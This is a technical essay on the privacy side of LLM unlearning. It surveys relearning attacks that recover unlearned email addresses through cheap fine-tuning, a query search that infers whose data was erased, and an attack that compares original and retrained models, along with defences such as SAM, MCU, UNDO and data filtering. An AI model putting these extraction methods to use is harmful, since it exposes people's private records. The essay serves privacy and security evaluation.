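The 69.9% result is little evidence about unlearning, because neither model had undergone it. The test shows at most that fine-tuning can bring out information that a model has partly forgotten or that its safety training keeps it from revealing. Chen and colleagues also had to infer from earlier research that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron emails. They had no version of GPT-3.5 trained without those emails, so they could not measure how many addresses it would have guessed anyway.

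GPT-3.5 could have generated many of the enron.com addresses from the company's naming convention, as GPT-2 may have done. Chen and colleagues don't give separate GPT-3.5 figures for addresses outside enron.com.

The jailbreak results don't show how many of the correct addresses were guesses. GPT-2 Large got some addresses right with five examples in the prompt, so it is odd that the far more capable GPT-3.5 got none. Most of the addresses it gave were not at enron.com, even though its prompt contained Enron examples. Its safety training had probably taught it to give made-up addresses. If so, the jump from 0% to 69.9% shows that fine-tuning removed this habit, but not how many of the right answers came from memory.

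Llama-2 is the closest thing to a control. Its developers tried to exclude websites with a lot of personal information, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that it was probably never trained on the Enron emails. But its score of 0% looks too low even for a model that was only guessing. After training on 100 Enron pairs, it gave some address in answer to 98.2% of the questions, and the retrained model in *PrivUn*, a smaller Llama, guessed some correctly after training on fewer examples. Something may have gone wrong with the Llama-2 run, so we can't use it to estimate how well GPT-3.5 would have guessed.

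The WikiText results have a different problem, which is that the locations come from public encyclopedia articles and a person's name is often a clue to their country. Still, a customer could use the service and ten examples to turn a model that gave no correct Enron addresses into one that gave hundreds. OpenAI acknowledged the findings.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

An outsider can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 test. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and in July it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

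The minimum amount of data was never much of a barrier on that platform. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires ten examples and recommends starting with 50, the number that the attacker has in *PrivUn*. The guide's sample job trains on 1,700 tokens over ten epochs, about a ninth of the 15,000 tokens in the attack priced above.

Other services are still open to new customers. Fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. According to its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can choose the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier, and Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results. Microsoft (2026) asks for at least ten lines of training data for its own service.

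Some companies also fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several versions of Gemma 4. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters. Tinker offers only LoRA, but customers can supply their own loss function and download the trained weights.

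Tinker therefore gives an attacker much of the freedom of a downloaded copy without their needing to own the hardware. This matters for the largest models. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so few people could train one on their own hardware even though anyone may download it.

Price is unlikely to stop anyone either. Services commonly charge by the training token. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, a 15,000-token attack would cost about 38 cents, and at ten times that price it would still cost less than $4.

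Screening might be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, two of which cover sensitive and highly sensitive data, and blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. It is unclear whether this would catch a relearning attack, because a model that gives out people's email addresses may look like an ordinary staff directory, and a general test is unlikely to include questions about a specific person such as Ines Corvane.

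Microsoft's checks seem even less likely to catch this attack. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which Microsoft wrote when GPT-4o was one of the company's most advanced models, describes a scan of the training data and a simulated conversation with the finished model. Both look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, none of which appear in a list of names and email addresses.

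Even so, a fine-tuning service offers some protection that open weights don't. The provider knows who the customer is, controls the weights, and can add a check for personal data at any time. A useful new version of the *Janus* test would need the provider's cooperation, since only the provider can say which records were in the training data and which it has unlearned.

### Where the attacker's records would come from

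Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has a few genuine records from the model's training data. They suggest that these could come from earlier leaks from the model or from publicly known parts of the training set. The Enron emails are public, so an attacker can easily get records from them, but can also look up an Enron employee's address there without attacking the model.

The same is true of much of the personal data that models learn from the web. If Corvane's address was once on a public page, a copy of that page may still exist in a web archive or a published training set. Someone could search for it without any machine learning and see from the page that the address is hers.

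A relearning attack makes sense only for someone who can get some of the records but not the one they want. One example is an employee whose company trained a chatbot on its personnel files, and who knows the details of a few dozen colleagues and wants those of another. Another is someone who has part of a stolen database. These attackers are realistic, but they are far fewer than the people who can download a model.

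Attackers without genuine records can still try substitutes, such as questions with the right wording or the model's own answers. These take almost no effort to obtain but usually recover less. Casper and colleagues' doubt that data is a bottleneck is therefore partly right for private records too, since the need for data hinders the strongest attacks but is much less of an obstacle to weaker ones.

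### Finding out whose data is missing

An attacker targeting Corvane doesn't need to know whether she asked for erasure. But someone might want to know who did, because a model's unlearning can itself reveal private information. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses to answer a question about that link but answers similar questions normally, the refusal reveals the link.

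The Targeted Active Search attack needs only the text of the model's answers, so it would work through an ordinary chat service. The attacker starts with questions about data that the model still has and replaces the names in them with blanks, which gives a list of names and a list of question templates. The attacker then looks for combinations of name and template that make the model refuse.

Trying every combination takes a lot of queries. With 200 names and 30 templates, for example, there are 6,000. The search therefore keeps a running estimate for each name of how likely it is to be the forgotten one. The estimate takes the form of a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of

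$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If both parameters start at 1, the mean is 0.5. At the default settings, a clear refusal to a question about one person adds about 4 to $\alpha$ and raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.83, while a normal answer adds 1 to $\beta$ and lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.33. A refusal counts for more because refusals are rare. Each template has its own estimate, which falls if the template produces refusals no matter who the question is about.

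The search chooses each question by drawing a random value from each distribution and combining the highest-scoring name with the highest-scoring template. This focuses the queries on the most suspicious names but still occasionally tests names with little data. The last tenth of the queries compares the top candidates using the same templates for each.

Au and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, after unlearning with DPO, NPO or LUNAR, which moves a model's hidden states towards those it has when it declines to answer. The search identified the forgotten person or pair with 100% accuracy. It reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions and used up to 99.7% fewer queries than an exhaustive search.

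These conditions favour the attacker. The attacker already has questions that name the forgotten person, which assumes that a developer erases only someone's private details and leaves the public ones. Only a few people or pairs have been forgotten, so the model's refusals to answer about them stand out. In *PrivUn*, however, gradient ascent on a fifth of the records suppressed everyone else's addresses almost as thoroughly as the targeted ones. In that case, an attacker couldn't tell from the model's silence about Corvane whether she had asked for erasure.

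The search also works only if the model responds unusually. A retrained model would make up an address for Corvane, so the search would find no refusal. This is a practical argument for the strict definition of unlearning that Yoon, Jun and No defend.

### Telling true answers from invented ones

An experimenter counts recovered records by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which an attacker doesn't have. In *Janus*, for example, GPT-2 XL got only about 34 of 1,618 social security numbers right. If it gave a number for everyone, the attacker would have nearly 1,600 wrong numbers and no indication of which 34 were right.

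If the model answers every question, its recovery rate $r$ is also the chance that any particular answer is correct. Suppose that the attacker has some outside way of checking answers, which accepts every correct one and wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the others. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)f}$$

If a check accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is 92% likely to be correct when the recovery rate is 54%, as in *PrivUn* after gradient ascent. That likelihood falls to 28% when the recovery rate is 3.71%, the rate at which *Janus* recovered addresses outside enron.com from GPT-2 XL.

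Some kinds of recovered data are easier to check than others. A bounced message rules out an email address, although a delivered one doesn't prove that the address belongs to the right person. Dates of birth and blood types are harder to check. A recovery rate of a few per cent may therefore mean a serious leak of email addresses but be nearly useless to someone who wants one person's blood type.

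Testing the model on a few genuine records held out from training gives a rough value for $r$, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer about Corvane is correct.

### Using an earlier copy of the model

An attacker who kept a copy of the original model does not need to reverse the unlearning, so it does not matter how well the unlearned version resists fine-tuning.

Having both versions can be better still. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, show that comparing them can reveal more than the original does alone, even if the developer has removed the data by retraining. Their attack involves no fine-tuning. It treats the original model as a retrained model that has moved part of the way towards the forgotten data. Let $p_{orig}$ and $p_{retr}$ be the two models' probabilities for the next token, and $q$ the probability that a model of the forgotten data alone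 would give. The assumption is that

$$p_{orig} \propto p_{retr}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is larger the more the original model trained on the forgotten data. Taking logarithms and solving for $q$ gives, up to a constant,

$$\log q = \log p_{retr} + w\,(\log p_{orig} - \log p_{retr}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The attack therefore favours tokens that became less likely when the developer removed the data. Suppose that, after "write to Ines Corvane at", the original model gives "ines" a probability of 0.4 and the correct token, "kestrel", 0.2, so on its own it would pick "ines". The retrained model gives them 0.5 and 0.001. With $w = 2$, each token's score is $p_{orig}^2/p_{retr}$, which is 0.32 for "ines" and 40 for "kestrel". The attack also ignores any token to which the original model gives an extremely low probability, since nonsense tokens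 could otherwise score highly.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7b on three datasets, then made retrained models by fine-tuning the same starting models with a tenth of the data left out. The attacker had the first half of each forgotten passage and tried to produce the second half. The table gives the share of passages the attacker recovered word for word.

| Dataset | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both |
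|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (news and books) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE (news and books) | Llama-2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama-2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama-2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The retrained model alone leaked almost nothing. Comparing it with the original more than doubled the leak from Phi-1.5 on two of the datasets, but for Llama-2 on MUSE most of the leak came from the original model alone. The comparison also added less when the original had trained for more epochs and memorised more. The main danger is therefore an old copy of the model, and comparing it with the retrained one increases the leak.

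A real attacker might do slightly worse than these results suggest. Wu and colleagues report that the choice of $w$ matters a great deal, and that the best value was about 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2 on MUSE. They could find these values because they had the forgotten text. A real attacker would have to guess, though the same two values also worked on TOFU and WMDP.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* concludes that unlearning can increase the risk to privacy, since releasing the retrained model lets attackers compare it with the original. Its conference version restricts the claim to settings where both models' probabilities are exposed. The restriction matters because a developer who retrains before the first release never exposes the original, which makes the attack impossible.

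Open-weight models are the obvious target, because users routinely keep old versions. With a closed model, the attacker would need to have saved the original's probabilities for the right questions before the developer removed the data. Old versions can also stay in use inside a service. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models running until it retires their base model. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, though it reserves the right to act sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Unlearning Corvane's address in a new version would not remove it from customers' fine-tuned copies of the old one.

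The amounts of data and compute measured in a benchmark apply only to attackers who never had the original model. That includes everyone outside the company if the developer unlearns the private data before the first release, but if the developer does so a year later, the people most likely to attempt recovery may already have the original.

### Why the law takes cost into account

In the European Union, the cost of an attack can affect whether data protection law applies to a model. The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, data is personal if its holder or anyone else could use it to identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". That judgment should take into account the cost and time required, the technology available and how that technology is developing.

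The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions. Authorities decide this case by case and should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used.

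If Corvane's address is recoverable by such means, the model itself may count as containing her personal data. In that case, the developer can't reject her erasure request on the ground that the model is anonymous. A relearning attack that costs cents in computation is hard to dismiss as too expensive, so the argument would mostly be about how hard it is for the attacker to get the data. The factors listed in the opinion include the cost and time needed to get any additional information that identification requires, which here would include fifty genuine records.

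Legality matters as well as money and time. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A developer could therefore argue that an attack using stolen records is not reasonably likely. That argument wouldn't apply to an employee who lawfully has colleagues' details, or to someone who rounds a downloaded model's weights to make it fit on a laptop.

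The test now depends more on who holds the data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people concerned. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

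The form of access could therefore matter in law as well as in practice. A company that uses an unlearned model through a service, without access to the weights or related records, could argue that it has no reasonable means of recovering anyone's address. A developer that publishes the weights would find this harder to argue, because people who download them may include Corvane's former colleagues.

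## Whether defences raise the cost

When recovering someone's email address costs a few cents, a developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs an unlearning method that makes the attack much more expensive or impossible. Researchers have proposed several, but have mostly tested them on hazardous biology, hacking, historical facts, news and books rather than private records. The exception is RAU, the method in *PrivUn* that pulls hidden states back towards the base model's. Fine-tuning still recovered about a third of the Enron records after RAU was applied.

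### Flatter loss around the unlearned weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours perform about as well as they do. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to unlearning. Let $L_u$ be the unlearning loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $L_r$ the loss on the retain set. The developer minimises the worst value that $L_u$ takes within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

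$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_u(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the weights that represents the attacker's fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the retain set. The most damaging small change points along the gradient, so for small $\rho$ the first term is roughly $L_u(\theta)+\rho\lVert\nabla L_u(\theta)\rVert$. The added gradient term penalises weights where $L_u$ is steep. If $L_u$ is flat around the final weights, a small change to them in any direction restores little of the private information.

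Fan and colleagues used NPO, with and without SAM, to make Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, forget hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned it on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows the model's accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing gives about 25%.

| Attack | Examples processed | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 20 | 43% | 30% |
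| 20 examples, 2 epochs | 40 | 60% | 37% |
| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 60 | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 60 | 63% | 55% |

Without SAM, repeating 20 examples three times recovers as much information as using 60 different ones, but with SAM, the 60 different examples recover much more. SAM therefore seems to increase the amount of data an attacker needs more than the amount of compute. This is better for the developer, since data is usually harder for an attacker to get.

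However, SAM doesn't greatly increase the data an attacker needs. Reaching 50% accuracy takes 40 examples with SAM and, by interpolation, about 28 without it. If each example has 512 tokens, even the largest attack in the table takes about 14 seconds on an A100 at 30% of its peak speed.

The protection also depends on $\rho$, which Fan and colleagues set to 0.01. A value ten times smaller gave little protection, and one ten times larger interfered with the unlearning. The attacker is not limited by $\rho$ and can keep fine-tuning until the weights are well outside the flat region.

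When the forget set was news or the Harry Potter books, relearning changed the model's word-for-word recall more than its ability to answer questions about the text. This is discouraging for private records, because something like an email address is only useful if it is recalled exactly.

### Invariance to later fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model aren't attackers. They want it to sort news stories or answer customers, and they may undo the unlearning by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent this by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss:

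$$L_u(\theta) + \lambda\left\lVert \nabla_w L_D(w\circ\theta)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2$$

$D$ is an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, $L_D$ is the model's loss on it, and $w$ is a dummy number that multiplies the model's output scores. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the outputs would not reduce $L_D$. In that one respect the model already fits the task, so fine-tuning has less to change. This condition is weak because it concerns only $w$, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so it is a little surprising that the penalty helps at all.

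The penalty does seem to make unlearning more resistant to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used school mathematics problems as $D$, then fine-tuned Zephyr on six tasks unrelated to biology until its performance on each levelled off. After plain RMU, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions from 32% to an average of 58%, close to the original model's 64%. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 32% to only 35%. Regularising on several datasets together worked no better than using the mathematics problems alone.

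The direction of the weight changes is consistent with this result. Fine-tuning moved the NPO model's weights partly back towards where they were before unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the fine-tuning and unlearning changes. With the penalty, the two changes were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.09).

Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. One epoch of fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set raised accuracy from 32% to 64% after plain RMU, and from 32% to 46% with the invariance penalty. With SAM, accuracy rose less, from 34% to 40%. The invariance penalty therefore mainly protects against fine-tuning that isn't intended to recover the forgotten information.

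On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training with NPO plus the penalty took 118 minutes, compared with 15 for NPO alone. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, gave the same average protection but took more than five days.

On the news articles, the model with the penalty scored exactly zero for word-for-word recall after every kind of fine-tuning. That may be too low, because a retrained model usually gets some common phrases right. On the Harry Potter books, the retrained model scored about 14. A score of zero suggests that the model with the penalty is still avoiding the text.

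### Changing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. When a model processes forget-set text, most of the variation in its hidden states lies along a few directions, called *dominant components*. The rest is spread across many *minor components*. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of that change.

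A simplified analysis gives the recovery along component $k$ after $T$ steps of fine-tuning as

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. Solving for $T$ shows that recovering a share $r$ takes $-\ln(1-r)/(c\sigma_k^2)$ steps. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

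Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components $v_1,\dots,v_K$ from each hidden state $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

The loss then mostly affects what remains. The best results came from combining MCU with MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, where facts seem to be stored, perpendicular to the original outputs. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient before each update.

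The attack was Deeb and Roger's, which trains the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other 20%. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on that 20%.

| Forgotten knowledge | Original, no attack | MLP Breaking, attacked | With CIR, attacked | With CIR and MCU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
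| Dates of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

These are strong results against an attacker who has most of the forget set. General damage to the models doesn't explain them, because the models scored within about 1.5 points of the original on MMLU. But CIR accounts for most of the improvement in every row.

The paper's preferred measure, the rise in accuracy caused by the attack, overstates the benefit of MCU. On hacking, the attack raised accuracy by 17.0 points with CIR alone and by 5.7 points with MCU. About half of that difference arises because the CIR model started lower, at 20.2%, which is below chance, while the MCU model started at 25.9%.

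In a second test, the attacker also had the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations. Accuracy after this attack was still only 28% to 29%. This is a useful stress test, but a real attacker who had the original model would question it directly rather than retrain the unlearned one.

MCU might suit private records better than hazardous knowledge. Training on other people's records mainly restores what all the records have in common. If MCU damages the part specific to each person, which includes Ines Corvane's address, then training on other people's records should do little to recover her address. The paper makes a similar argument, but nobody appears to have tested it on names and addresses.

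### A bounded loss and longer unlearning

JensUn, a method from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", and to answer all others as the original did. Both parts of its loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$JSD(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

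Unlike the KL divergence alone, the JSD is bounded, and its gradient starts small. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability $q$, the gradient at the model's output has size $2(1-q)$ for KL and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JSD. At $q=0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. The KL version therefore changes the model sharply before the retain loss has any effect, while the JSD version lets the two losses stay in balance, so the developer can unlearn for longer without ruining the model.

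Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 facts that Llama-3.2-3B had learned in pretraining. The facts covered five historical subjects, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all of about 30 versions of the question. The original model answered 76 of the 100, and the unlearned model answered one or none.

The attacker then trained on the 40 facts about two of the subjects. Of the 60 facts about the other three, the attacker recovered 3 after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. When the attacker had 10 of the 20 Salem facts, it recovered one of the other 10 after 1,000 steps.

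If the original model knew about 76% of those 60 facts, the longest attack recovered roughly a fifth of what could be recovered. That is one of the best held-out results for knowledge from pretraining, but the attack was probably not strong. If it used batches of 16, as Singh and colleagues' other attacks do, 1,000 steps would repeat the same 40 questions 400 times, and most of the training would go into memorising those answers. They give only one learning rate for their attacks, and they did not run the same 1,000 steps on the original model, which might also have lost some of the other facts.

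Resistance to fine-tuning depended on the length of unlearning as well as the choice of loss. Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered 23% of the facts after 200 steps of JensUn, but only 3% after 400 steps, when the model's ordinary answers were still about as good as the original model's. Rounding the weights to four bits recovered no facts. It is unclear why training a model to say "No idea" should remove facts rather than hide them, since either result would give a low loss.

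### Distillation into a partly randomised copy

The other methods start from the weights that hold the information. A developer could instead train a new model to imitate the unlearned one, a process known as distillation. The new model, or student, learns from the unlearned model's outputs and never receives its weights, so facts that the teacher hides have no obvious way across. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests this idea and a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). UNDO starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

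$$\theta_{student}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the student keeps 40% of each weight, plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it performs almost as well as the teacher on the retain set. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the information still hidden in the teacher's weights, but the student takes longer to repair.

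The experiments compare UNDO with the best possible alternative, a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. If $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after a relearning attack, then

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{UNDO}-P_{unlearned}}{P_{filtered}-P_{unlearned}}$$

Suppose an attack raises the unlearned model's accuracy to 80%, the filtered model's to 20% and the UNDO model's to 50%. Robustness is then 0.5, because the UNDO model's accuracy is halfway between the other two. It would be 0 if UNDO added nothing to unlearning, and 1 if the UNDO model resisted the attack as well as a model never trained on the material.

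In the main tests, small models that had learned English and Korean had to forget Korean, and small models that had learned four kinds of arithmetic had to forget multiplication and division. The attacker then trained each model on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and the score was the worst result for the defender. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the amount of distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

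UNDO saves less compute than it does training steps, because each distillation step also runs the teacher. If the teacher is the same size as the student, this adds a third to the operations, so 60% to 80% of the steps takes 80% to 107% of the operations. UNDO mainly saves the work of finding the unwanted material throughout the training data.

For a model with 3.2 billion parameters pretrained on a trillion tokens, running UNDO for 70% of the pretraining steps would take about $1.8\times10^{22}$ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100,000, while the attack it defends against costs cents. A developer who already planned to distil the model into a smaller one would pay little extra.

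The results were less clear on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed the model's relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by almost five points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training, so more text might have repaired the model better.

Successful unlearning can protect private records more than it can keep a model from regaining a skill such as a language. A model that was never trained on Korean can still learn it from Korean text, so a robustness of 1 only makes the attacker start from the beginning. But training on other people's records can't teach a model Corvane's address if the address was never in its training data.

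But private records may leak through distillation in a way that knowledge of Korean doesn't. A student that imitates all of its teacher's probabilities might copy the kind of unusually low ones that Hu, Tian and colleagues used to recover postcodes. A teacher that gives every answer a similar probability would be safer, and UNDO's main tests used such a teacher.

### Never learning the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tested removing the unwanted material before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist. One version removes all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The other version applies a small classifier to the flagged documents from the last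 stage of training and restores those it classifies as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

The attacker fine-tuned on 24,453 biology documents for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking (the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested), and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking on its own, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

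This attack uses about 40,000 times as many operations as the ten-epoch attack with 50 private records. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would still cost only about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and they expect data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark that supplied their documents cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

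Filtering out a known topic is much easier than filtering out scattered private records. Hazardous biology has its own vocabulary, so a list of words finds most of it. Corvane's address could be in an email signature, a club newsletter or a forum post, among documents with nothing else in common. A filter can recognise the form of an email address and mask it, but it would also mask addresses that companies publish for customers. Someone's year of birth or blood type has no distinctive form. Corvane may also ask for erasure years after training, when filtering her record would mean retraining the model.

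In other ways, private records are well suited to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. An address is very precise knowledge. The filter wouldn't have to be perfect either, because models rarely reproduce an address that occurred only once in their training data. Removing 48 of 50 copies might protect an address almost as well as removing them all.

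But the evidence on narrow subjects is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering gave little lasting protection for niche scientific topics, and a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. *Deep Ignorance* does not directly address records spread thinly across a training set.

### Developers' figures and outside tests

The gap that Casper and colleagues found between developers' figures and outside tests is smaller than it appears, because developers count examples and outside testers count steps. Developers report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, some methods withstand several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Three hundred steps in batches of 16 process 4,800 examples, so the two ranges overlap.

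The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from developers attacking their own models. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers. They have published the models, so others can try stronger attacks.

Repeated tests of one method are better evidence of a gap. The next table shows four tests of NPO with SAM. The first three use multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and the last uses Singh and colleagues' historical facts.

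| Test by | Attacker's data | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 60 forget-set examples | 26% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 forget-set examples | 44% | 46% |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | 80% of the forgotten facts | 29% | 62% |
| Singh and colleagues | Other facts | 15% | 58% |

The first two tests share three researchers, a base model and nominally the same attack of 60 examples for one epoch, but accuracy rose by 29 points in one and by 2 in the other. The second model had forgotten less to begin with, and the learning rates may have differed. So the number of examples and epochs alone doesn't determine how strong an attack is.

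In the third test, SAM lowered accuracy after the attack by about five points on biology but made almost no difference on hacking or event dates. The fourth test is weaker evidence because Singh and colleagues say they could not get SAM to work well on their data even before the attack.

A defence may also do well because the test covers few kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues note that many methods train against a narrow class of tampering and fail against others. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, RMU was mismatched with the attack because it changed only layers 5 to 7, while the attacker could change every layer. UNDO's tests are broader because they take the worst of several learning rates and, on hazardous knowledge, use seven different attacks.

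A model can also appear to resist fine-tuning because it has lost fluency. Casper and colleagues find that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR does. MMLU can miss this because the model only has to pick one of four letters. After gradient difference, Singh and colleagues' model scored 57.5% on MMLU, close to the original's 59.6%, but its written answers often repeated a single token. A judge that compared its answers with the original's gave it a win rate of 22%, where 50% would mean equal quality. A short attack may not restore enough fluency for such a model to output an address that its weights still hold.

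Finally, a defence may only slow training. SAM works by flattening the loss, and the theory behind MCU concerns the number of steps recovery takes, so a higher learning rate may partly overcome both. Wang and colleagues' results are reassuring here, since their protected models learned the six new tasks about as well as the others (82.3% average accuracy, against 82.4% after plain RMU).

The same check would be easy to run for private records. An evaluator could invent some people, fine-tune both the unlearned model and the original on their addresses, and compare how long each takes to learn them. If the unlearned model is also slow to learn the invented addresses, its slow recovery of the old ones is not good evidence that those were removed.
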